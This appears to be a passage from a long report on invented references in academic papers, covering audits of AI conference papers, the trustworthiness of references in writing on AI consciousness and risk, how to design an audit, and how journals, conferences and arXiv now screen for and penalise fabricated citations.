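Paper mills are the main alternative explanation for the increase. Resnik and Hosseini, in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026), suspect that people rarely invent references unaided, and they know of no reported case. *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, however, describes paper mills as producing fictitious texts since the 1960s, often with fabricated references. But the baseline already includes the mills' activity before 2023, and it was flat. To explain the increase, the mills would have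 had to change their methods or expand very suddenly at about the time chatbots arrived.

Paper mills probably contribute. The *Lancet* team found 11 papers from 2025 in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 invented references in total. Their subjects were as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the problem is concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers, where others have found more paper-mill activity. However, mills can use chatbots too, so an invented reference can come from both a mill and a chatbot. Mills also don't easily explain why so many affected papers in PubMed Central have only a few unmatched references, unless the mills copy the rest of their lists from real papers.

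Changes in indexing could produce a false rise if an archive started taking in different kinds of papers. This is a concern for the *Lancet* audit, because PubMed Central's mix of journals may have changed and the audit's count depends on how software assigns identifiers. It is less of a problem for Zhao and colleagues, who excluded PubMed Central preprints because the archive had only recently begun to include them. SSRN had an influx of papers from other fields, so they also repeated that analysis with social science papers only, and the rise remained. To explain their results, indexing changes would also have had to affect four collections, run by different organisations, at about the same time.

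Topaz says that the *Lancet* audit shows the problem exists but does not establish its cause, and that paper mills and changes in indexing and review have contributed to it. Given all the evidence, language models are very likely the main cause of the rise since 2023. It is still unknown how many of the invented references came through paper mills and how many came from ordinary authors who did not check their references.

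## Invented references in AI research papers

AI researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences, most of which put every accepted paper online for free, so the field is easy to audit. Audits of 2025 papers found invented or badly distorted references in roughly 1% to 5% of them. The figure depends partly on the conference, but even more on what the auditors counted.

### The rise at AI and computing conferences

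The sharpest increase is in computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences in the field. They found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The rate also rose during 2025, from 1.8% at NAACL to 1.9% at ACL and 3.7% at EMNLP.

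Sakai and colleagues used software to extract 741,656 references and keep those that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference. The software then searched four databases for the titles, which left 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked these by hand and counted a reference as invented if they could find no such work, or if the closest work differed in at least two important details, such as the title and the authors. Some of the references they counted as invented are therefore distorted references to real works.

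The researchers stopped checking each paper once they found an invented reference, so the study gives the share of papers with at least one invented reference but not the share of references that are invented. The share of papers is a minimum because the software skipped most references to journals, books and other conferences. Most of the suspicious papers had no invented references. Only 5% of papers with one suspicious reference had an invented one, compared with 77% of those with four or more.

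Papers with invented references also passed more selective review. At NAACL and ACL in 2025, about half of the affected papers were in workshops. At EMNLP, 105 of the 154 affected papers were in the main conference or in Findings, a companion volume for good papers that are not accepted for the main programme.

Computing education has a smaller and more recent problem. Denny and colleagues, whose audit will appear at the 2027 SIGCSE Technical Symposium, started with 113,588 references from papers published since 2021. All 30 invented references they confirmed were in papers from 2025 and 2026. At the symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one. These counts are also minimums, because the method could catch an invented reference only if it named a computing education venue or had a title similar to one in the digital library of the ACM, a large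 computing society. About 64% of the references met neither condition and were not checked.

Neither audit includes a long pre-chatbot record of how often AI papers cited works that nobody could trace. Xu and colleagues compiled one for four AI conferences and four computer-security conferences. They compared the titles of 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers with database records and web search results. A team of 16 then spent about a month checking the 2,530 references that matched nothing. More than half were genuine, and another fifth were to websites and other non-academic sources. Of the 739 bad references that remained, 603 were to works the team could not trace, and 136 were to real works but got details seriously wrong.

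Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had a bad reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, and 1.61% did in 2025. So nearly 1% of papers had this problem before chatbots existed, and the share rose by only about 0.7 percentage points in 2025. The share stayed flat in 2024, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the steep rise began in the middle of that year, since many 2024 conference papers had been submitted by then.

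Some of the older errors look like a chatbot's. A 2022 security paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from the 2021 meeting of OSDI, an operating-systems conference, but the proceedings contain no such paper. Sixteen papers cite AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more reliable, under a title it never had. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title in the "cite" button of OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use for peer review, and think the error may have started there. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors can pick up invented references from Google Scholar or reference-management software, and that such a reference does not prove that an author used AI.

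Other references are more clearly invented. A NeurIPS 2025 paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the "Journal of Software Engineering". Xu and colleagues found no such article, and the bland names are typical of those a language model makes up.

### Why the NeurIPS figures differ

The best-known audit comes from GPTZero, which sells a reference checker. For *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and published 100 bad references that company staff had confirmed. They give the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a separate analysis of the same references, uses 53, but GPTZero's published list includes 51. Both round to 1.1% of the papers scanned.

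Two of the entries list their authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and three have arXiv numbers that end in "XXXX". One paper, on measuring uncertainty in language models, contains 13 of the 100 entries. About a dozen entries give the title of a real work with the wrong authors or venue. One of these credits DeepFM, a method for predicting which adverts people will click on, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who are known for their paper on Adam, a method for training neural networks.

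Russinovich and colleagues found a much higher rate. They ran RefChecker on accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, and counted only references that cited non-existent works or listed largely wrong authors. About one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS, and the same share at USENIX Security, had at least two references that probably met these criteria. Some papers had five or more, and award-winning papers were also affected.

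GPTZero's 1% counts papers with at least one bad reference, while the 5% from Russinovich and colleagues counts only papers with at least two. On GPTZero's list, 29 papers have two or more, which is 0.6% of the papers scanned. By that stricter count, the rate Russinovich and colleagues found is about eight times GPTZero's, rather than five.

The difference in definitions does not explain this, since GPTZero's is the broader of the two. It includes references in which a model seems to have added or dropped an author or guessed a first name from an initial. One entry on the list gives the correct title of a 2024 paper but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who is not an author and names the wrong conference.

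A more likely reason is that GPTZero's list is incomplete. Shmatko and colleagues say they found hundreds of bad references, but they published only 100. If the full number were 400, spread across papers in the same way, about 4% of papers would have at least one bad reference and 2.4% would have at least two. The published entries may also be the most blatant. Only about an eighth have real titles, whereas of the 30 that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 combined a real title with false authors.

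False alarms may also account for some of the gap. If a checker wrongly flagged 0.9% of genuine references, independently of one another, about 5% of papers with 40 genuine references would have at least two false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, fewer than one such paper in 1,000 would. Russinovich and colleagues report that bad references usually made up less than 1% of all references, so their paper-level figure is reliable only if the false-alarm rate was very low. However, they found increases after ChatGPT's release at several of the conferences, which a steady rate of false alarms can't produce.

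Xu and colleagues confirmed a bad reference in only 11 USENIX Security papers from 2020 to 2025. Russinovich and colleagues' figure of one in twenty would mean about 22 of the 438 papers that Xu and colleagues collected from 2025 alone, each with at least two bad references. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so they would have missed real titles with false authors. Unless they also missed many invented titles, most of the references behind Russinovich and colleagues' figure must either have real titles and false authors or be false alarms. False authors could well be that common, since language models get co-authors wrong far more often than titles.

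To get comparable figures, the auditors would have to scan the final versions of the same papers, use the same rule for how many wrong authors make a reference bad, and count papers with at least one such reference. People would then have to check random samples of the references each tool flagged and those it passed. Running the same tools on NeurIPS papers from before ChatGPT would show how much of the total is new. On present evidence, at least 1% of NeurIPS 2025 papers have an invented or badly distorted reference. A rate of 5% or more is plausible, but that depends heavily on how many references with false authors are real cases of this.

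### Submissions to ICLR 2026

Submissions should have more invented references than accepted papers, which have already been through peer review. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, reports a scan of 300 papers under review at ICLR. GPTZero's tool flagged 90 of them, and its staff confirmed an invented or distorted reference in 50, or 17% of the papers scanned.

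That percentage may not be representative of submissions in general. Esau and colleagues call the 300 papers a "sample set" and do not explain how they chose them. If the sample were random, about 3,250 of the conference's 19,525 submissions would have been affected, yet Esau and colleagues predicted finding only hundreds.

The conference's own count also suggests a lower figure. In a review of that year's process, ICLR (2026) says that the organisers ran their own automated check and that "many submissions" had references that did not exist or were grossly wrong. They rejected every paper in which people confirmed such a reference, but they desk rejected only 779 papers, or 4.0% of submissions, for violations of any kind. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, some of which may also have had invented references, but a true share as high as 17% would still be surprising.

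In the ICLR scan, GPTZero's tool flagged 40 of the 250 papers in which the staff confirmed no problems, or 16%. At that rate, it would flag more than 2,500 clean papers among 20,000 submissions, and people would have to clear them all. BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations* quotes a much lower estimate from Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, who worried that a tool with 99% accuracy would falsely flag 200 of 20,000 submissions. That estimate is too low because the 99% is the share of flawed references that GPTZero says its tool catches, and the company acknowledges that false alarms are more common than misses.

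### What a bad reference predicts about the paper

The NeurIPS board said that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The board suggested that authors may have given a language model a partial description of a real work and asked for a formatted reference.

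At least one entry on GPTZero's list seems to have arisen in roughly this way. A paper presenting AutoSciDACT, a system for automated scientific discovery, cited a nonexistent work, "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation", by Azabou, Weber, Ma and others. The researchers told GPTZero that an error had occurred when the reference was generated, and that they had meant "Mine your own view", a 2021 preprint by Azabou and a different group of co-authors. If that is right, they had a real source in mind, and the error does not affect their experiments.

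A paper with one bad reference is more likely to have others, as İlter's audit of AI surveys showed. On GPTZero's list, 29 of the 51 affected papers have at least two. Denny and colleagues found 30 invented references in 14 papers, including seven in one paper. But Xu and colleagues found that only about one in nine affected papers had more than one bad reference, perhaps because their count includes many ordinary human errors.

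Evidence about the quality of the research is weaker. Of the 50 ICLR submissions on GPTZero's list, 45 had average reviewer ratings of 4.5 out of 10 or lower, and the median was 3. Esau and colleagues wrote that some of the 50 averaged 8 and would almost certainly have been published. Only two averaged 8, but BetaKit reported the claim as if it applied to all 50.

Low ratings are also normal at ICLR, which accepted 27% of submissions. Without the ratings of the other 250 papers in the scan, we can't tell whether those with invented references did worse than usual. Reviewers who noticed an invented reference may also have marked the paper down for it. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in manuscripts that arXiv rejected than in those it accepted, but arXiv's moderators do not judge whether results are correct.

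Zhao and colleagues found that invented references on arXiv also tend to occur in papers with more AI-written text. Goldman reports an estimate by Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, that about half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or used AI heavily. In the published list, however, GPTZero's own detector labelled two of the 51 papers as probably AI-generated and 20 as probably a mixture of AI and human writing.

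NeurIPS says that Pangram, a different detector, classed about 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. Comparing that with two out of 51, or 4%, means very little because there are only two papers and the detectors differ. Many researchers also use AI to improve their English, which has no bearing on whether an experiment worked.

The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* raises the most important question: whether the affected papers also contain factual errors. Counting bad references can't answer it. A direct test would pair each affected paper with an unaffected one on the same topic from the same conference. Researchers who didn't know which was which would then rerun the code, check the proofs and compare any results quoted from other papers with the originals. Sakai and colleagues name the affected papers they found, so such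 a study could start with those.

Without that evidence, a reader has to consider what the paper uses the reference for. Tian told Goldman that citations are especially important in AI because results are hard to reproduce, and a citation lets other researchers trace a result to something they can test. This is true when a paper takes a number, a method or a theorem from the work it cites. If a proof relies on a theorem from a non-existent paper, it has a gap until someone proves the theorem or finds a real source for it. A comparison with another system's score is worthless if the score comes from a non-existent paper.

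Many references in AI papers do much less than this. A typical paper has a "related work" section that lists earlier research on the topic, often citing several papers in one sentence, and deleting one of these citations would leave the experiments unchanged. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* argues that many references are ornamental. It recommends that conferences judge papers mainly on their scientific substance, and suggests that a recorded AI-assisted literature search could be better evidence than many related-work sections.

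Invented references still raise a worry about carelessness. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post criticising NeurIPS's response, argues that the conference should have signalled that it would not tolerate such references in future. A reader commented that putting a title into Google Scholar to see whether the paper exists "is not a big ask". Authors who skipped that check may have skipped others, such as checking that no test questions had leaked into a model's training data. Readers can't see most of those checks, so they have to trust that the authors did them.

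The more of a paper's work other people can check, the less an invented reference should count against the paper. If the code and data are public, a reader can run the experiment and largely ignore a garbled entry in the related-work section. If neither is public and several references are to works that do not exist, readers have little reason to rely on the results until someone else has reproduced them.

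## How far to trust references in writing on AI consciousness and AI risk

Nobody seems to have published an audit of the references in writing on AI consciousness or AI risk. The general audits must include some of this writing, since many papers on both subjects are on arXiv, but none gives a separate figure for it. Readers can rely only on a few documented cases and on what the general audits found about similar papers.

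The case closest to AI risk is a paper on whether the US legal system is ready for the challenge that AI poses to human values. It cites *Legal Positivism: A Critical Introduction*, supposedly by the Cambridge legal philosopher Matthew Kramer and published by Edinburgh University Press. Kramer, quoted in Leiter Reports' *Article on whether U.S. legal system is ready* (2023), says that nobody has written a book with that title and that the press has published none of his books. When he searched the web for the title, he found a request made to a chatbot a few months before the paper circulated, which suggests that the reference came from a chatbot.

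Two other cases concern narrower harms from AI. In the lawsuit *Kohls v. Ellison*, an expert on AI misinformation gave the court a declaration citing a non-existent article on deepfakes, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Androids Dreaming of Electric Sheep* recounts. In the paper on AI that the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted in May 2026, a high school student argued that biased algorithms can worsen inequities in health care, according to Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student* (2026).

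These cases, along with a draft AI policy that listed false sources, show that people who write about the dangers of AI can be misled by it too, but not how often this happens. None of them is about AI consciousness, and no published source seems to document an invented reference credited to one of the best-known writers on AI consciousness or AI risk.

Such references probably exist, because invented references tend to use prominent names. Zhao and colleagues also found that invented references list fewer authors than real ones. A made-up article by a single author might look odd in a biomedical paper but normal in philosophy, where people usually write alone. If an unfamiliar title is credited to someone like David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, the quickest check is his own list of publications.

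### What the general audits suggest

Much of the writing on AI consciousness and AI risk appears as preprints, single-author papers, essays and forum posts. In their audit, Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates of invented references on SSRN, a preprint server, and among single authors and small teams. So one might expect this literature to be worse than average.

Being a preprint is not a reliable warning sign, since bioRxiv had a slightly lower rate of fabricated references than the journals in PubMed Central. Single authorship is probably a weaker warning sign in philosophy than in biology, because it is so common in philosophy. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) is a single-author draft that Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, wrote for a Cambridge series of short books and put on his own web page with a request for comments. Neither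 its draft status nor its single authorship is a reason to doubt its references.

The risks also can't simply be multiplied. Suppose single-author papers have twice the average rate of fabricated references and social science preprints have three times the average. Single-author social science preprints won't necessarily have six times the average, because the same inexperienced authors may account for both increases.

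The length of the reference list also matters. If invented references were spread randomly at the arXiv rate of 0.39%, an essay with 10 references would have a 4% chance of containing at least one, and a review with 100 would have a 32% chance. In practice, invented references cluster, so both figures are too high, but a short essay is still less likely to contain one. Forum posts are harder to assess because the general audits left them out. They mostly link to sources instead of listing them, and a reader can test a link with one click.

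Automatic checks would probably make this literature look worse than it is, because databases miss many forum posts and system cards. Some authors check their references themselves. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), a preprint on how to measure honesty in AI systems, reports that all its references were checked against bibliographic sources before submission. Readers can spot-check that claim by looking up five of them.

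All of this makes it reasonable to expect some invented references in the field, but it doesn't show how common they are or help in judging a particular paper. To judge a paper, a reader should check the references that its argument depends on. When a philosopher argues that chatbots would be conscious under some theory of consciousness, the reader can judge much of the reasoning without looking anything up. But a claim that a model deceived its testers in a safety evaluation is only as reliable as the report it cites.

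### What SocArXiv and LessWrong turn away

In November 2025 SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped taking new papers about AI for 90 days. The pause covered papers that tested or proposed AI models and papers with theories about the future of AI, which would include a good deal of writing on AI risk. SocArXiv exempted papers that a peer-reviewed journal had already accepted or published. It also considered, case by case, empirical research on AI in society, such as a study of how AI affects workers in an organisation.

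SocArXiv introduced the pause because it was receiving a record number of submissions, many of them poor and machine-written, and volunteers had to read them. Philip Cohen, its director, wrote in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* (2026) that the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators, encourage "AI-oriented authors" to go elsewhere, and give SocArXiv time to write a policy.

SocArXiv's *AI Policy* (8 March 2026) lets authors use language models for translation, copy-editing and data analysis if they disclose it. It also lets them use language models for literature searches if the paper reports original research and the author attests to close supervision, such as verifying the sources. They can't use generated text verbatim. Anyone who submits AI-generated content must have confirmed that the cited sources exist and that the paper describes them accurately.

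Other parts of the policy seem likely to catch amateur writing on AI consciousness in particular. SocArXiv does not allow authors to "interview" a language model as if it were a person. It tells moderators to watch for grand theories with "fanciful equations", untestable claims, and papers that merge several major theories into a new paradigm without engaging with any of them. engrXiv, a preprint server for engineering, has adopted a version of these rules in its *AI Policy*.

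Neither Cohen nor the policy gives a count of invented references, and the moderators' list of warning signs doesn't include them. So the pause is good evidence that SocArXiv was getting more weak papers about AI than its volunteers could handle, but very little evidence about those papers' references. The pause may also have moved some of the papers to sites with less screening. SocArXiv points authors to aiXiv, which accepts work that language models have produced.

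LessWrong, the forum where a lot of writing on AI risk first appears, applies a stricter rule to at least some posts. Its automated rejection notice reads "No LLM generated, assisted/co-written, or edited work." One post that received this notice, *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Stochastic Parrots*, presents itself as a systematic review and statistical analysis of consciousness in language models. It reports finding 50 well-documented cases of relevant behaviour in a search of 5,168 records, and it raises the probability that current models are conscious from a starting estimate of 0.1% to 6–12%.

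In odds, that is a move from 1 to 999 to somewhere between 64 and 136 to 999. The 50 cases together would have to be about 64 to 136 times more likely if the models are conscious than if they are not. The references are the data here, so a few invented ones could change the answer. But the rejection notice doesn't mention references, and the post may not contain any invented ones. LessWrong's rule excludes AI-written posts, even those with perfect bibliographies, and doesn't cover invented references in human-written posts.

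In February 2026, Research Square, another preprint server, withdrew *The Consciousness Bottleneck*, a preprint on mirror neurons in neural networks, because the paper listed language models as authors. This withdrawal also had nothing to do with references.

### AI-written text in philosophy

Philosophers write much of the serious work on AI consciousness, and *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much AI-written text they publish. Noichl ran a free detector called MELD on papers from two respected open-access journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and from two preprint archives. In a sample of nearly 12,000 published papers dated from 2021 to 2026, the share flagged as AI text rose after 2022 and reached about 12% in 2026. Only 568 papers came from the two journals, so most of the published papers were presumably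 copies that authors had put in the archives.

Noichl set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. If that error rate still holds, and the detector catches nearly all AI text, the true figure for 2026 is about 11% rather than 12%. But Noichl was looking for any text that had gone through a model, so the 12% includes papers whose authors had a model translate or polish their own sentences. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) describes the 12% as philosophy with "some AI assistance". Noichl also warns that detectors may miss text from the newest models for a while, which would make the figure too low.

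A count for law journals was much lower. Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write* (2026) says that Julian Nyarko found some sign of AI text in 9 of 273 articles (3.3%) that top law reviews published in 2025. The estimated share of AI-written words exceeded 5% in only five of them. This doesn't show that philosophers use AI more than lawyers, because Nyarko looked at an earlier year and used Pangram, a detector whose maker reports a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, a hundred times stricter than Noichl's threshold.

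None of these figures is a rate of invented references. An author can have a model rewrite every paragraph and still take every reference from a library catalogue, or write every word unaided and paste in a bibliography from a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between AI-written text and invented references on arXiv. Linacre (2026) reports in *Philosophically speaking* that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* deliberately published a mostly AI-written article in August 2026 to start a debate about what scholarship is, so AI authorship in that case was not a sign that the editors had missed something.

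Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, gives another reason to care who wrote a text. He argues that if an expert chose the words, that is some evidence that the view deserves attention, which readers need because they have little time and can't check everything. He thinks that agreeing with a model's draft takes much less thought than writing one. Dale Miller objected in the comments that publication in *Ethics* is already such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters who wrote it.

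Miller has a point about the quality of arguments, since reviewers read them. The point is weaker for references, as Demas's commentary in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* showed.

### How to audit this literature

An audit would be fairly simple to design, though laborious to carry out. The auditors would need a sampling frame, which is a list of works to sample from. For AI consciousness, they could start with an online bibliography, which includes works such as Dresp-Langley's *Artificial Consciousness*, and add philosophy preprints from the PhilSci Archive. The archive has 186 items under artificial intelligence, but the auditors would have to screen them for subject and date, because they include a 2011 paper on computational complexity and one on the foundations of physics.

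To find writing on AI risk, the auditors would need to search arXiv, the main forums and the websites of research institutes. A hand-compiled bibliography probably favours better-known works, so they should search databases for writing on AI consciousness too. They should also remove duplicates, since the same text may appear as both a forum post and a preprint. A smaller sample from 2020 to 2022 would provide a baseline.

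The auditors should then divide the list into groups, or strata, and sample each one separately. Otherwise the most common kind of work would dominate the sample. Sensible groups would be journal and conference papers; preprints; institute reports and system cards; and essays and forum posts. The overall rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the literature. Suppose the four groups make up 20%, 50%, 10% and 20% of the literature, and 1%, 4%, 1% and 2% of their works have an invented reference. The overall rate is then 2.7%, whereas a simple average would give 2.0%.

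Software can clear the references that match a database record. Two people should then look up each remaining reference by hand, without seeing each other's verdicts or knowing whether a detector has flagged the paper as AI-written. A third person should settle disagreements. Denny and colleagues' standard would be suitable for judging whether a reference is fabricated, since it requires a demonstrably false detail as well as failed searches.

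Many references to web pages and reports will never meet that standard, so the auditors should report them separately as unresolved. They should also check a random sample of the references that the software passed, to find errors it missed. Sakai and colleagues stated that their data were current as of 4 January 2026. Dated copies matter here because authors can replace a preprint or edit a post at any time.

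Even a clean result has limits. If *n* randomly chosen papers include no affected ones, the 95% upper bound on the true rate, *p*, is the value that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 papers this gives 0.99%, so the auditors could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of papers are affected. That assumes they catch every affected paper. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises to 1.2%.

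Measuring a rate takes more papers than ruling out a high one. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the auditors need about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

A reasonable guess for *p* is 3%, close to the 2.59% that Sakai and colleagues found in computational linguistics papers from 2025. For a margin of one percentage point, *n* is then about 1,120 papers. If the list has only 2,000 papers, about 720 would be enough.

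These numbers are for a simple random sample. If the auditors took 280 papers from each of the four groups, the overall margin in the earlier example would widen to about 1.2 points. The margin for a single group with a 3% rate would be about two points, which is too wide to compare groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 2% rate in journals and a 4% rate in preprints, they would need about 1,140 papers of each kind.

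Most of the work would be checking references by hand. At 50 references per paper, 1,120 papers contain 56,000 references. If the software left as large a share unresolved as İlter's did in surveys of AI research, people would have to look up about 18,000. At the pace of Xu and colleagues' team of 16, that would take about seven months, although many of the references would be links that take only seconds to open.

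It would make sense to audit 300 papers first, which would show how long the other 820 would take. If nine of the 300 had an invented reference, the estimated rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6% to 5.6%.

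## What journals, conferences and preprint servers do

Editors and conference organisers have to decide how to look for invented references and what should happen to authors who include them, even without better estimates of how common such references are. Most venues now hold authors responsible for anything a language model writes in their papers, but the penalty for an invented reference ranges from a request for revision to a year's ban.

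### Asking authors to disclose AI use

Most academic publishers require authors to disclose that they used AI, but Naddaf and Quill report that publishers differ over which uses count. The large AI conferences differ too. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR said it would desk reject papers whose authors had used language models extensively without disclosing it. For 2027, ICLR requires every paper to include a section on how the authors used AI, and provides an example of the detail it expects. NeurIPS asks for less in its 2026 handbook, where it tells authors to describe a language model if it is an important, original or unusual part of their method, but exempts spell-checking, editing and basic coding help.

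That exemption probably covers asking a model to format a reference, which the NeurIPS board suggested some authors had done in 2025. Disclosure rules would therefore miss one of the more innocent ways that bad references get into papers. They also miss dishonest authors, and a paper with an honest disclosure can still contain invented references. The rules are mainly useful after an editor has found an invented reference and wants to know how it got there.

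Conferences hold authors responsible for what they submit. In its 2026 guidelines for papers on datasets and evaluations, NeurIPS holds authors fully responsible for their references and tells them to verify their citations. The penalties in its handbook for breaking its code of ethics include revoking a paper's publication and informing the authors' institutions. For position papers, which argue for a view, NeurIPS requires people to write the text themselves and allows AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. Under ICLR's 2027 rules, a substantial falsehood written by a model counts as the authors' own ethics violation and may lead to desk rejection.

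ICML, one of the large machine learning conferences, can reject a paper for breaking any of its submission or ethics rules. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, it also keeps the names of people who violate its ethics standards and may give them to other conferences and journals that ask. Its best-known enforcement in 2026 concerned reviewers' use of language models, not references. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers desk rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with those papers had broken language model rules they had explicitly agreed to follow.

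### Checking before and after acceptance

ICLR's 2026 procedure is the best documented. Software extracted each submission's references and searched for them in several databases and on the web. The organisers knew that it raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs, the researchers who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, therefore looked at the flagged references first. The program chairs, who run the whole selection, then checked every flagged reference, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. The program chairs desk rejected every paper with a confirmed fabricated reference, and authors could appeal.

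GPTZero, which is developing a screening tool with ICLR, told Naddaf and Quill that it had checked more than 700,000 references in the submissions and flagged 9,000, or about 1.3%. If three people each spent two minutes checking every flagged reference, the work would take 900 hours in total. A conference with 18,000 reviewers can manage that more easily than a journal with two editors.

The program chairs said that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references, but declined to say how many they had rejected for this reason. The flagged manuscripts made up 5% of submissions. Even if every flag was right, that is well below the 17% that GPTZero found in its own sample.

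ICLR also ran an AI-text detector on every submission and told area chairs which papers seemed to contain a lot of AI-written text. But it said it would act only if someone found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference. Organisers care so much about references partly because people can verify that a cited work does not exist, but not a detector's guess about who wrote a paragraph.

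ACL ran its automated check much later. During review for its 2026 conference, reviewers themselves noticed many non-existent references, and those submissions were desk rejected. The program chairs then used software to check the final versions of the accepted papers. They felt able to do this because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. Senior researchers confirmed the flagged references by hand. More than 100 accepted papers cited works that did not exist. The chairs rejected all of these papers, acknowledging that some authors might already have made travel plans.

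ACL's executive later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. Authors can't regain their place by replacing the reference, so one bad reference can delay a paper by months and require a new set of reviews. ACL's rule applies whether a person or a language model produced the reference. The chairs therefore don't have to prove how the error arose.

Checking only the accepted papers would have cut ICLR's work by nearly three-quarters. But by then reviewers have already spent time on papers that the conference will throw out, and authors lose an acceptance they have already been given.

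A conference could instead run the software when authors upload a paper and let them fix any references it flags. That would prevent many honest mistakes and clear up most false alarms. But an author who had read none of the sources could delete the flagged references and keep the rest. Reviewers would then receive a paper that looked less suspicious but was no better researched.

Journals have also started screening for fake references. Alison Johnston, a political scientist who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that in January 2026 she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because of them. Johnston uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match a published bibliography, then looks those up by hand. The publisher Frontiers says its tool flags various possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, and that some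 turn out to be harmless. The two figures aren't comparable, because Johnston counted confirmed cases at one journal.

Publishers respond to hallucinated references differently. Springer Nature says it withdraws any submission found to contain them. Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision instead if the errors don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct, and Wiley may ask the author to clarify minor problems. Johnston's journal, which Taylor & Francis publishes, is stricter than its publisher and bars the authors from resubmitting the paper.

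### arXiv's restrictions

arXiv can't rely on reviewers, since it posts papers before peer review. It has nearly 300 volunteer moderators, who now handle about 1,000 papers a day, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news site that carried a summary of a report in *Nature*. Over the past year arXiv has tried both to reduce the number of papers they have to read and to punish careless authors.

*Attention Authors*, a notice arXiv posted on 31 October 2025, announced the first restriction. arXiv would consider computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder reports that arXiv doesn't regard this as a new rule, because it never officially accepted such papers, though moderators had let some through. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those on the social effects of technology.

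arXiv's reason was that these categories contained a lot of AI-generated text, but it published no figures. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested the claim with two detection methods. AI-generated text was indeed more common in review papers than in others. But other papers are so much more numerous that they included almost six times as many AI-generated ones, so the rule leaves most of the problem alone. It also affects some subjects far more than others. The category called Computers and Society, where authors post a good deal of work on AI policy, could lose half its papers.

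İlter's audit of AI surveys also provides no evidence that review papers contain more invented references than the rest of arXiv. A better argument for the rule is that it saves moderators' time.

### The one-year ban

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv will ban individual authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had written. His examples were hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments, such as an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers. Authors may still use language models. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and the authors can appeal.

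Dietterich wrote that after the year is up, arXiv will take an author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that this announcement was a thread on X, not a formal page on arXiv's site. But Dietterich confirmed the policy to *Nature*. He said arXiv had long punished violations of its code of conduct but until recently had no standard penalty for careless use of AI. arXiv was publicising the penalty as a deterrent.

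A chatbot's comment left in a paper is nearly conclusive evidence, but an invented reference may be less conclusive because authors sometimes copy one from a template or another paper. Several invented references that appear nowhere else, with bland author names and dead DOIs, are much harder to explain innocently. arXiv's wording seems to require its section chairs to tell these cases apart, while ACL's rule does not.

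### How arXiv has enforced it

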